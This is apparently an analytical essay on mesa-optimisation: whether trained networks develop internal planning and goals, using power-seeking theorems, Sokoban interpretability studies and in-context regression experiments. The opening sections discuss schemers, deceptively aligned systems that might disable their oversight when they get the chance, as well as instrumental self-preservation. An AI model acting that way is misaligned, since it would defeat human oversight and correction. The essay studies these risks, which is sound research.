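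But selection could spread the tendency only because it already existed, and the example doesn't require a system to know it is being selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that selection could favour equally. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward. Schemers, the deceptively aligned systems, want influence as a means to something else. Kludges are collections of narrower aims, such as flattering users, that happened to lead to selection during training.

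As with the red doors, we can't tell the three apart by their behaviour in training, but they may behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable its oversight when it got the chance, whereas a kludge would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. Selection makes surviving systems likely to act in ways that help them survive, but survival need not be their goal.

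Selection can also continue after deployment. The same post predicts that AI motivations will change through something like human cultural evolution once systems have better memory, learn continually and can communicate with other copies of themselves. Ideas and habits could then persist because they spread well between copies. This would be the most direct way for a motivation to grow without any programmer rewarding it, but the post gives no model of how fast it would happen or which motivations would spread.

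### How a means might become an end

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps it achieve another goal. Money, energy and staying switched on help with so many goals that agents with very different final goals might all seek them. Alex Turner and colleagues made this idea precise in their power-seeking theorems, where power means, roughly, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

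In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it must stay for good wherever it ends up. Each of the four final states has a different reward. Four rewards can go to four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so entering the corridor is the best policy in three quarters of cases. The theorems extend this counting to environments with suitable symmetries, where for most reward functions the best policy keeps more options open.

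The theorems describe the best policies for given reward functions, so they start with a goal and derive power-seeking from it. "Most" also gives equal weight to each way of assigning the rewards, which is as doubtful here as it was for goals, so the theorems can't give the probability that a trained network will seek power. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader suggested that an agent good at seeking power would need a model of the world, since it would have to estimate how well it could do at many different games. Wentworth expected a theorem like this to hold, but it wouldn't show that systems with world models seek power.

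For a structural pressure to create a new final goal, the agent would have to start pursuing a means for its own sake. One way this could happen is if doing so saves computation. Suppose a robot has 100 tasks, and charging its battery first helps with 95 of them. One version of the robot spends three steps on each task working out whether to charge, or 300 steps in all. Another likes having a full battery and always charges. If charging takes two steps, this robot wastes only ten steps on the five tasks where charging doesn't help, so training that favours speed would favour it. But if charging took 80 steps, it would waste 400, and the robot that works out whether to charge would do better.

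This is the argument for proxies, applied to a means that is useful for nearly everything. Reinforcement could have the same effect, because whatever made the robot charge was active before many different rewards. Something similar seems to happen to people with money, which some keep accumulating long after they have any use for it. Both processes still depend on reward, however. The programmers never rewarded a full battery itself, but they rewarded the results of having one, and they could discourage the new goal by adding tasks where charging reduces reward.

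To find out whether a means has become an end, we need a situation where it no longer serves its original purpose. If the robot keeps charging after its last task, it probably values charge for its own sake, though it might instead be acting out of habit or mistakenly expect more tasks. Experiments on self-preservation in language models face the same difficulty.

### Survival by design

Two papers from 2026 try to describe agency or learning without an ordinary task reward. Self-maintenance is important in both, so the main question is whether a system's drive to maintain itself emerges or the designer built it in.

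Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, starts from active inference, a theory on which organisms act and learn so as to avoid surprise. An organism can reduce surprise by improving its predictions or by changing the world to match them. Kapelko represents the first with curiosity, a drive towards situations that the agent predicts badly, and the second with empowerment, the amount of control its actions give it over the future. An agent is then a system that minimises

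A = α·L_curiosity + β·L_empowerment + γ·L_mesa

where the last term covers any other goals in the system and α, β and γ are weights. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state that follows. For example, a robot that can reliably choose among four rooms has two bits of empowerment. It has none in a locked cell, and none if every door leads to a random room.

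Kapelko shows that six familiar instrumental goals, including self-preservation and gathering resources, all fit under curiosity or empowerment. This is unsurprising, because empowerment measures control and most of these goals are ways of getting it. The paper also assumes that the fundamental goal of any living system is to maintain its own existence. Survival is therefore part of the definition of an agent, so the table of instrumental goals can't be evidence that a survival goal emerges.

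Kapelko's more ambitious claim is that agency will probably emerge by itself in large models. Kapelko accepts that only a tiny fraction of possible functions are agentic, but argues that training finds them quickly because the function A is smooth and convex (shaped like a bowl, with no false low points). The paper addresses smoothness but never demonstrates convexity. The formula also seems to need a minus sign, since minimising a positive multiple of empowerment would make the agent less powerful.

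A third difficulty is that the estimate of speed uses results about how many parameters a network needs to approximate a given function. For a network with 20 layers and ten billion parameters, Kapelko obtains an error of 10⁻³⁶⁰ by treating a lower bound on the number of parameters as a sufficient number. Even a correct figure would show only that a network can represent A, not that training it on some other task would produce A. The paper reports no experiments. Its proposed measure of agency compares a system's behaviour with an ideal agent's, so it would at best detect a behavioural objective.

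Ran (2026), in *Learning Beyond Optimization*, asks how a system could know when to change itself if nobody had given it an objective. Ran argues that active inference doesn't answer this, because it replaces the task reward with another quantity to minimise. In Ran's alternative, a network's activity changes quickly while its connections stay fixed. A "badness" score B rises when the activity has slowed down without settling into a stable pattern. A stress variable Z accumulates the score:

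Z(t + 1) = (1 − λ)Z(t) + λB(t)

When Z passes a threshold, the network changes its connections for a limited period. Because stress accumulates gradually, the network doesn't react to brief trouble. If λ is 0.01 and badness stays at its maximum of 1, stress takes 69 steps to rise from zero to 0.5, and reaches only about 0.1 after ten steps. Each period of change also adds to badness.

In simulations, stress built up and fell in repeated cycles. The connections stayed nearly constant for long periods and then changed in short bursts. When Ran let the connections change continuously, the network remained stable but drifted, with no separate episodes. This is good evidence that the threshold produces the episodes.

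Ran wrote the badness score, the threshold and the cost of change by hand, so the system isn't evidence that a goal emerged. Another rule cuts a period of change short if stress isn't falling enough, so lower stress counts as success in this design, even though no algorithm calculates how best to reduce it. If Ran had fixed badness at zero, stress would have stayed at zero and the connections would never have changed. The network also has no task and no outside world to act on, so its self-regulation is closer to a thermostat's than to a planner's. Ran claims only that the system organises its learning into episodes, and leaves open whether this kind of regulation could support open-ended intelligence.

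## Do networks learn to plan when no planner is built in?

The four views predict different things about what is inside a trained network. If varied tasks favour internal search, a network trained on hundreds of thousands of different puzzles should contain machinery that tries out possible moves and compares them. If structure determines the objective, the criterion used in that comparison may differ from the reward wherever the difference did not reduce reward during training. If training builds local dispositions, researchers should find many small rules that respond to nearby features, and nothing that scores whole plans. If becoming competent forces a network to form goals, the network should at least encode the effects of its actions. Researchers can't test much more of that view on a network that has only done one task.

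### A network that plays Sokoban

The most detailed evidence comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have an 8-by-8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. Networks train on 900,000 levels and are tested on new ones, so memorised solutions are little help. In the usual version, each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, pushing a box onto a target adds 1, pushing it off again subtracts 1, and finishing the level adds 10. The total reward is therefore 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 for a 30-step solution and 10 for a 40-step one.

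*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network that later researchers analysed. It is recurrent, and the state it carries from one move to the next is a stack of grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The network updates these grids by convolution, applying the same small rule at every square, mainly to the values at that square and its eight neighbours. The best version has three convolutional layers and runs all three in sequence three times per move, so it performs nine layers of computation between seeing the board and acting.

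No part of this design predicts what a move will do or compares moves, and the training is model-free. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new Sokoban levels. An ordinary convolutional network solved 92 per cent, and three designs with some planning structure built in solved 84, 57 and 56 per cent. A network can therefore play Sokoban well without a built-in planner.

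Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. Researchers give the network more time by showing it the same board repeatedly before letting it move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that six of these thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent. The improvement shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On the levels that the network solved only with extra time, it had been putting its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

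However, a large collection of rules of thumb might also need time to settle. The improvement shows that the network can use extra computation, but not what that computation does.

### Reading the plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan directly. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Their agent had the same design as the one above, but they trained it separately, with a penalty of only 0.01 per step.

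Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a particular fact from a network's internal values. One probe used the values for a single square to predict in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it. They scored the probes by F1, a measure that is 100 per cent when a probe finds every case and raises no false alarms. In the network's second layer, the box probe scored about 93 per cent for each direction when it was also given the values for the eight neighbouring squares. A similar probe given only the board scored about 41 per cent. The box probe was therefore reading information about future pushes that the network had worked out, not just solving the puzzle itself.

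Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a timed list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for such a list did only slightly better than probes given the board alone. The plan is more like arrows drawn on a map, and the agent follows the arrow at its current position.

The arrows change as the network computes. Several grow at once, usually starting near boxes and targets and extending towards each other. In some levels the network first marked a direct route to a target, then replaced it with a longer one that avoided an obstacle. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it would later do.

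To test whether the arrows cause the behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. When the choice concerned the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer they changed. When it concerned a box's path, the figures for the three layers were 56, 73 and 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar size worked in at most 34 per cent of cases.

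These levels were specially made, and most were variations on 25 designs of each type. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar interventions on difficult levels from the standard collection. They could redirect a box in at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5 per cent of cases, as long as the push didn't immediately trap the box. The average success rate for individual directions was 49.3 per cent. When they stopped intervening, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it. A network following a fixed habit triggered by the altered pattern would be less likely to recover in this way.

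### Walking in circles to gain time

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. Each step lowers its reward by 0.1, so training should have removed this behaviour unless it was useful. They proposed that looping gives the agent's layers time to improve the plan before it makes a push that it can't undo.

Several results support this. Most of the roughly 13,700 loops the researchers recorded began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. At the start of a loop the box probe scored 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at matching moments in levels without a loop. The score then rose by about 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. Giving the agent six thinking steps before it moved removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced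 a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same route afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

They also retrained the network with the option of standing still, for a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in loops. The total time it spent on both stayed roughly constant.

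In this setting, the time penalty is also the reward the network gives up for more computation. The network has only nine layers of computation per move, but an extra move gives it nine more and lowers its reward by 0.1. Ignoring any delay to later rewards, a loop of four steps lowers the reward by 0.4, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of earning the final reward of 10 by more than four percentage points.

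The agent's loops don't show that the network represents a need to think. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop scored 31 per cent, not much better than the 12.8 per cent from answering "yes" every time. Reinforcement could instead have produced a simpler disposition, such as walking about until the signal for a push is strong enough.

### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of this process from the network's weights, the parameters that connect one value to another. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, carry parts of the plan. Twenty of these record future movements of boxes, ten record movements of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the network will push a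 box to the right from there. Of the other 37 channels, 21 have no clear interpretation, and the rest mainly record things such as the positions of the targets and the next move.

Suppose a box is six squares to the left of a target, with empty floor between them. The network's input filters first raise activity in the "box right" channel near the box and near the target. Small grids of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then copy this activity from one square to the next. Some carry it forwards from the box and others backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. These weights encode how a push changes a box's position, so they are part of a learned world model, even though the training was model-free.

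Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These have smaller weights than the kernels for going straight, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it. Walls produce negative values that stop the path from growing through them, and similar negative values stop it at the target.

The same kernels remove paths that fail. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative value there spreads back along it and weakens the earlier steps, so another route can replace it. In one 20-by-20 level, the network extended a path back from the target until it hit a wall, abandoned that branch and found the correct route. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the planned route went through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, this kind of intervention prevented the neighbouring part of the path from fading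 in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that store distant plans, and in 48.9 per cent for channels that store immediate ones. The researchers suggest that the second figure is lower because negative values in those channels have other uses.

If two routes leave a box in different directions, the network chooses between them by a winner-takes-all mechanism. Each direction's channel strengthens itself and suppresses the others at that square, so a small initial advantage grows into a clear choice. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two routes start with strengths of 0.52 and 0.48, and each update sets a route's strength to 1.5 times its own value minus half the other's. The gap doubles with each update, and after five updates the strengths are 1.14 and −0.14.

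Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

The network also has to handle plans for different times. One box may need to move right across a square that another box may need to cross downwards much later. Long-term channels, which cover roughly 10 to 50 moves ahead, store the later push so that it doesn't interfere with the earlier one. After the first box has passed, the signal for the later push moves into a short-term channel. The network also copies each box's path, shifted by one square, into the agent's channels, because the agent must stand behind a box to push it. Other channels pick out the direction stored at the agent's square, and the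 final layers turn it into a move.

### Testing the account

In one test, the researchers removed the network's memory of the plan by setting the previous values of chosen channels to zero at every step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent when applied to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5 per cent when applied to the other 37. Applying it to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

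In another test, they changed the channels at 10,000 points in play to make the agent take a different move from the one it would otherwise have taken.

| Part of the network changed | Agent took the intended new move |
|---|---|
| Final next-move channels | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
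| Box-direction probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

The high scores near the output are unsurprising, because those channels hold the chosen move. The 86.3 per cent score for box paths is more informative about planning. Agent paths score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

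Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers improve the network. It was trained on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls) and failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15, because the signal faded along very long paths. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25, though a larger multiplier could leave the plan stuck on a wrong route. The improvement is good evidence that the account describes the real mechanism, since the researchers couldn't have worked out which weights to change from a loose description of the behaviour.

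Four networks trained from other random starting points had similar channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all connections. In the main network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the network's route.

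### Does the network care how long a path is?

The strength of a path works somewhat like a value, an estimate of how good it would be to follow that path. Targets raise it, dead ends lower it, and the network uses it to choose between routes. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so a longer path to the same target should have a lower value, but the researchers found no such reduction.

The network usually takes short paths anyway, because they are quicker to complete. If two routes begin growing at the same time and spread at the same speed, a route of seven squares connects before one of 13 and then suppresses it. The preference for short paths comes from this difference in timing, so the strength signal does not have to measure distance.

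Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this by writing two partial routes, of 13 and seven squares, into the network's starting state, each with two squares left to complete. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger signal, and the network chose it even though its six extra pushes reduced the reward by at least 0.6. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

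The researchers conclude that the network's objective differs from the one in its reward, though they call the difference benign. Their case resembles the lamp and the button, because in ordinary levels "first to connect" and "shortest" usually pick the same route.

I would be more cautious about calling it a different objective. Breadth-first search, a standard computer algorithm, explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and continues outward until it reaches the target. It finds the shortest route without scoring any route for length. If someone altered its memory so that a long route seemed nearly complete, it would return that route, but we wouldn't normally say this revealed a hidden preference for long routes. The experiment with 13 and seven squares shows how the network's preference works, but it doesn't show that the network would choose badly in an unaltered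 level.

The network does contain something that tracks path length. Besides choosing moves, it estimates future reward, and the training algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. Taufeeque and colleagues think the estimate probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. But it has no direct part in the choice of move, and the signal that selects paths does not take account of distance.

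### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say they have shown that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes their network from networks that only fit a small model to their input.

The strict reading requires both internal search and an explicit criterion. The evidence for search is quite good. The network generates alternative routes, extends them using a partial model of how boxes move, drops those that fail and selects among the rest. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they could find no separate value for each plan. The winner-takes-all mechanism makes a comparison that their study had not found, but it compares directions at a square and doesn't give complete plans a total score.

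The evidence that the network has a mesa-objective, in the sense of an explicit criterion, is weaker than the evidence that it plans. The path signal is both the plan and its evaluation, so no separate component takes in a proposed solution and returns a score. If the definition of a mesa-optimiser requires such a component, the network performs a kind of search without representing an objective, but it qualifies if the objective can be spread across target signals, obstacle signals and competition between paths. I think the network meets a moderately generous version of the strict definition.

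The loose reading requires only good predictions of behaviour, and we can usually predict what the network will do by assuming that it is trying to put every box on a target. It also adapts its plan when researchers add extra boxes or make walls appear and disappear. But this assumption sometimes predicts the wrong behaviour. In one simple level from the 2024 study, the network endlessly tries to put two boxes onto the same target. We wouldn't expect this from its goal, but it might happen because local path signals don't coordinate the boxes properly.

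The network is made of small rules that mostly act on neighbouring squares, as an account based on local dispositions would suggest, but together these rules produce a plan that stretches across the board and up to 50 moves ahead. The result therefore fits parts of two views that seemed opposed, and finding local rules in a network is no longer a good reason to conclude that it can't plan.

We can also learn little from this network about which goal training would produce if several fitted the reward. Every training level showed the targets in the same way, and the reward came from pushing boxes onto them. The levels had no incidental feature, such as the colour of a door, that could be changed to separate one possible goal from another.

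### Chess and rhyming verse

Researchers have found signs of planning in larger networks, but have not explained them in as much detail. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its usual tree search. In positions with a clear best line of play, a probe of the network's internal values predicted with 92 per cent accuracy the best follow-up move after the opponent's reply. Changing the values on the square of that later move also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of immediate move.

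Bush and colleagues describe this as evidence of look-ahead but not of a wider capacity to plan. Unlike the Sokoban network, which had no planner to imitate, Leela's network learns to match the choices of a tree search that programmers wrote, so its look-ahead may be a compressed copy of that search. In 2019, Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that copied a planning process almost perfectly should count as planning. It seems reasonable to say that it should, but such a network is weaker evidence that reward alone leads to planning.

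In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence that their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the second line, then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. It had apparently chosen the last word in advance and composed the earlier words to lead up to it, although its initial training only involved predicting the next word.

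This is some evidence of planning by Bush and colleagues' definition, because the model represents a future outcome and that representation changes what it writes before reaching it. It is less clear how much evaluation the model does. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations of language models rest on the effects of interventions and hold only for the particular prompt. Their own account comes from the Sokoban network's weights, so it applies to any level. They also mention similar findings about future words in a simple block-stacking task.

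When a model plans a rhyme, as when it writes a proof, the aim comes from the user's request. Planned rhymes therefore support the claim that networks learn to prepare for later outputs, but they provide almost no evidence of a lasting mesa-objective.

### What the experiments varied

Guez and colleagues chose Sokoban partly because its irreversible moves seem to demand planning, and the network has both memory and a grid-shaped internal state. To learn which of these features lead to planning, we need experiments that change one feature at a time and look inside the resulting network.

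Taufeeque and colleagues did vary recurrence, by training a ResNet, a convolutional network that keeps no state between moves and has more than twice as many parameters as the recurrent network. A box probe scored 84.5 per cent on the ResNet, about the same as on the recurrent network. The ResNet builds its plan afresh for each move as information passes through its layers. After the full training run, it solved 59.4 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6 per cent for the recurrent network. A network can therefore represent a plan without recurrence, but recurrence lets it improve the plan over several moves, which makes walking in circles useful.

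Smaller changes to the recurrent design support the same conclusion. A version with one layer, run once per move, also formed plans and walked in loops, but its plans were less accurate further ahead. Bush and colleagues trained a version with one layer run nine times per move. It solved 84.9 per cent of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8 per cent more of the medium-difficulty ones. Having several layers seems to help, as does having time to compute.

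The evidence on local convolutions is much less complete. Guez and colleagues tested a recurrent network with the same number of layers and repeats but without the grid-shaped state. It solved 74 per cent of levels, compared with 99 per cent for the convolutional version. They compared only solve rates, so we don't know whether the network planned less, planned in another way or relied on rules of thumb. This is a serious gap, because the convolutional design makes the observed method unusually easy to learn. Its grid-shaped state lets the network represent a plan square by square, and its weights naturally pass signals from one square to the next.

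All the Sokoban studies used irreversible moves. Comparing the standard game with a version where the player can also pull boxes would show whether the risk of getting stuck encourages planning or mainly makes waiting worthwhile. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in the maze game Mini PacMan, which has no boxes to trap, but it differs from Sokoban in many other ways. The studies that looked inside networks also used the same large set of training levels, so they can't show how varied the levels must be before planning works better than storing responses.

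The penalty for each step would also be easy to vary. It was 0.01 for the agent that Bush and colleagues studied and 0.1 for the others, but their training runs differed in other ways too. Training otherwise identical networks with a range of step penalties would show whether a high enough penalty makes the path signal itself encode distance, or whether the race between paths is always sufficient.

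## Which pressures turn a memorising network into a general learner?

The Sokoban studies do not show how varied training must be before a network stops relying on stored solutions. Researchers have tested this on a much simpler task, in which the network only predicts numbers and the researchers can change one pressure at a time.

The network receives a list of example pairs, followed by a question. In the simplest version, the list might be 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the question 3 → ?. The hidden rule is to multiply by 2, so the answer is 6. The next list follows a different rule. In most experiments, each input contains eight or more numbers, and the rule multiplies each one by its own weight and adds the results. A network that answers correctly for a rule that wasn't used in training must be learning from the examples in the list, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context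 learning.

The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models. For each position in the input, their attention layers score how relevant other positions are, then add up information from those positions in proportion to the scores. Before adding up the information, standard transformers pass the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them all positive with a sum of one. Linear attention omits this step, so it is easier to analyse.

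### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Suppose we wanted to solve the example above by gradient descent. We would start with the rule y = Wx, set W to 0, and measure its error on the n examples by

L(W) = (1/2n) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W from 0 to (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. With η = 0.3, W becomes 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5. The answer to the question is then 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which is closer to 6 than the initial 0.

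A linear attention layer can do the same calculation in a different order. It multiplies the question by each example's input, which gives scores of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then sums the outputs, weighted by these scores, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.15 gives 4.5 again.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out parameters that make a linear attention layer perform this step. They then trained a layer on lists of ten examples, with a new rule for every list, to see whether it would find the same solution. The trained parameters closely matched the constructed ones, apart from a difference in scale that didn't affect the output. Both versions also failed in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training, because their step size is fixed. With η = 0.4, one step gives exactly the right rule,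 W = 2, for the inputs 1 and 2, but it gives W = 8 for the inputs 2 and 4.

The researchers called trained transformers mesa-optimisers because gradient descent had produced a network that itself performed gradient descent. But the architecture allowed few good alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better on this kind of task than one step of gradient descent. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) reaches a similar result for predicting the next item in a sequence, under some assumptions about the data and the initial parameters.

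The layer's calculation can also be described as kernel smoothing, a statistical method that averages known outputs, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the question. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent for one layer, but argue that kernel smoothing doesn't capture what deeper networks do. Their trained two-layer network did better than two steps of plain gradient descent, and closely matched a version that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than in others. This looks more like optimisation, because each layer improves on the answer from the one before.

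The 2022 training explicitly rewarded learning from example pairs. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest case, each sequence had its own linear rule that turned each item into the next. The first layer learned to join each item to the one before it, in effect creating example pairs, which later layers used to improve the prediction. As sequences grew longer, the error of a seven-layer network fell in almost the same way as the error of seven steps of an algorithm the researchers had designed. They had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the network, so the match is good evidence that the network had learned a similar algorithm.

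### Do language models work this way?

All of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial data. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

Standard language models use softmax attention, but a single softmax layer couldn't match the gradient step in the 2022 experiments. This may not matter much in deeper networks. The 2023 study replaced softmax layers one at a time with linear layers that imitated them. When the inputs had enough dimensions, this made little difference except at the first layer.

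A more serious difficulty is that several algorithms can give similar answers. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to establish whether trained transformers match the proposed constructions. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2025), Lu, Letey and colleagues still found no clear consensus on which algorithm full transformers use, even for linear rules.

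A rival explanation comes from work on language models. An induction head is a circuit that finds an earlier item similar to the current one and copies whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Anna Smith" and the word "Anna" appears again, the circuit predicts "Smith". Its first stage joins neighbouring items, as the first layer does in the 2023 study, and the appearance of this stage during training coincides with better in-context learning in language models. The two explanations differ on whether the network then copies the best match or fits a rule to all the pairs. Copying works badly for random lists of numbers, because close matches become rare as the lists get longer, but it could be more useful for text, which repeats itself much more. It therefore remains a hypothesis that language models perform gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt.

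### How many tasks are enough?

In the 2022 study every list had a new rule, so the network couldn't memorise the rules. Raventós and colleagues instead fixed the number of rules in advance and trained the network on each one many times. Each input had eight numbers, each list had up to 16 examples, and the outputs included some random noise.

They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes the hidden rule is one of the training rules. It averages those rules, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the rule's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. The general predictor, ridge regression, allows any rule but treats rules with large coefficients as less likely. When the input is a single number, its estimate of the coefficient is Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²).

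Suppose that training used only the rules y = x and y = −x. The two examples have inputs 1 and 2, the query input is 3, and σ² is 0.25. To keep the numbers simple, the examples contain no noise.

| Hidden rule | Correct answer | Memorising predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x (in training) | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| y = 2x (new) | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

The memorising predictor does better on the old rule because it chooses among fewer possibilities. On the new rule, it would pick the nearest rule it had memorised, however many examples it received.

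An eight-layer network behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on up to about 64 rules (2⁶). With 1,024 rules, it did better than the memorising predictor on new rules, but not as well as the general one. With 32,768 rules (2¹⁵), it matched the general predictor, even on rules far from any it had trained on.

To find where the behaviour changes direction, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training without adding rules. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more training encouraged memorising. Above it, more training made the network more like the general predictor, even though the network met each rule more often. A smaller network with four layers had a lower threshold, at about 2,900 rules (2¹¹·⁵).

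The memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training rules, however many there are. Above the threshold, the network therefore learns a solution with a slightly higher loss on the base objective. Something other than the loss must favour that solution, which makes this an unusually clear case of structural pressure. One possible cause is that the network can't store so many rules precisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a memorising predictor whose stored rules were blurred by the amount that worked best on new rules. The network still did better than this predictor, so imprecise storage isn't the whole explanation.

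They also changed several features of the network and the task.

| Change | Network | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | 8 layers | Lower |
| Greater width | 8 layers | None |
| Greater width | 4 layers | Higher |
| More layers | 4 layers | Higher |
| Inputs of 8, 16 and 32 numbers | 12 layers | About 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ rules |

Weight decay penalises large parameters, so its effect fits the idea that simplicity bias favours compressed solutions, although it also made the predictions worse overall. Extra capacity delayed general learning in the small network, as we would expect if it gave the network more room to store rules. The last row is encouraging for general learning because the threshold only doubled each time the input size doubled, while the number of rules needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with input size.

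### Comparison with the 2019 model

The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues also has a threshold above which inner search becomes worthwhile. Extra training didn't move this threshold in the worked example, and Raventós and colleagues likewise found that doubling the number of training steps didn't move theirs.

However, the reasons for the two thresholds differ. In the toy model, search takes over because it performs better on the training instances, whereas in the regression experiments the general solution takes over even though it performs slightly worse on the training data. The argument that training favours short descriptions fits the regression result better, since one formula can replace thousands of stored rules.

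The experiments also make generality unusually easy, because one formula solves every linear rule and doesn't become harder to build as rules are added. In the toy model, each instance needs its own policy. Linear regression therefore can't show whether a general search would stay as easy to build in realistic environments.

Even on the memorising side of the threshold, the network has to infer from the examples which of its known rules applies, rather than just look up answers. The experiments therefore compare a narrow kind of inference with a broad one, and neither involves a search among actions. They support the claim that task variety makes networks more general, but provide much less evidence about whether it makes them plan.

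### Loss against complexity

Why would training settle on a solution with a higher loss? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that two influences compete. Networks have a bias towards simple solutions from the start, while evidence about which solution predicts the data better builds up during training. Their formula gives the log odds of the memorising predictor against the general one:

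log odds = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here t is the number of training steps and ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss on the training tasks. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the evidence builds up. ΔK is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorising:

ΔK = log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

K is the length of the shortest program for each predictor. The researchers estimated this length by compressing the predictor's code and data. The memorising program has to include the list of training tasks, so it gets longer as tasks are added. The exponent β determines how much complexity matters.

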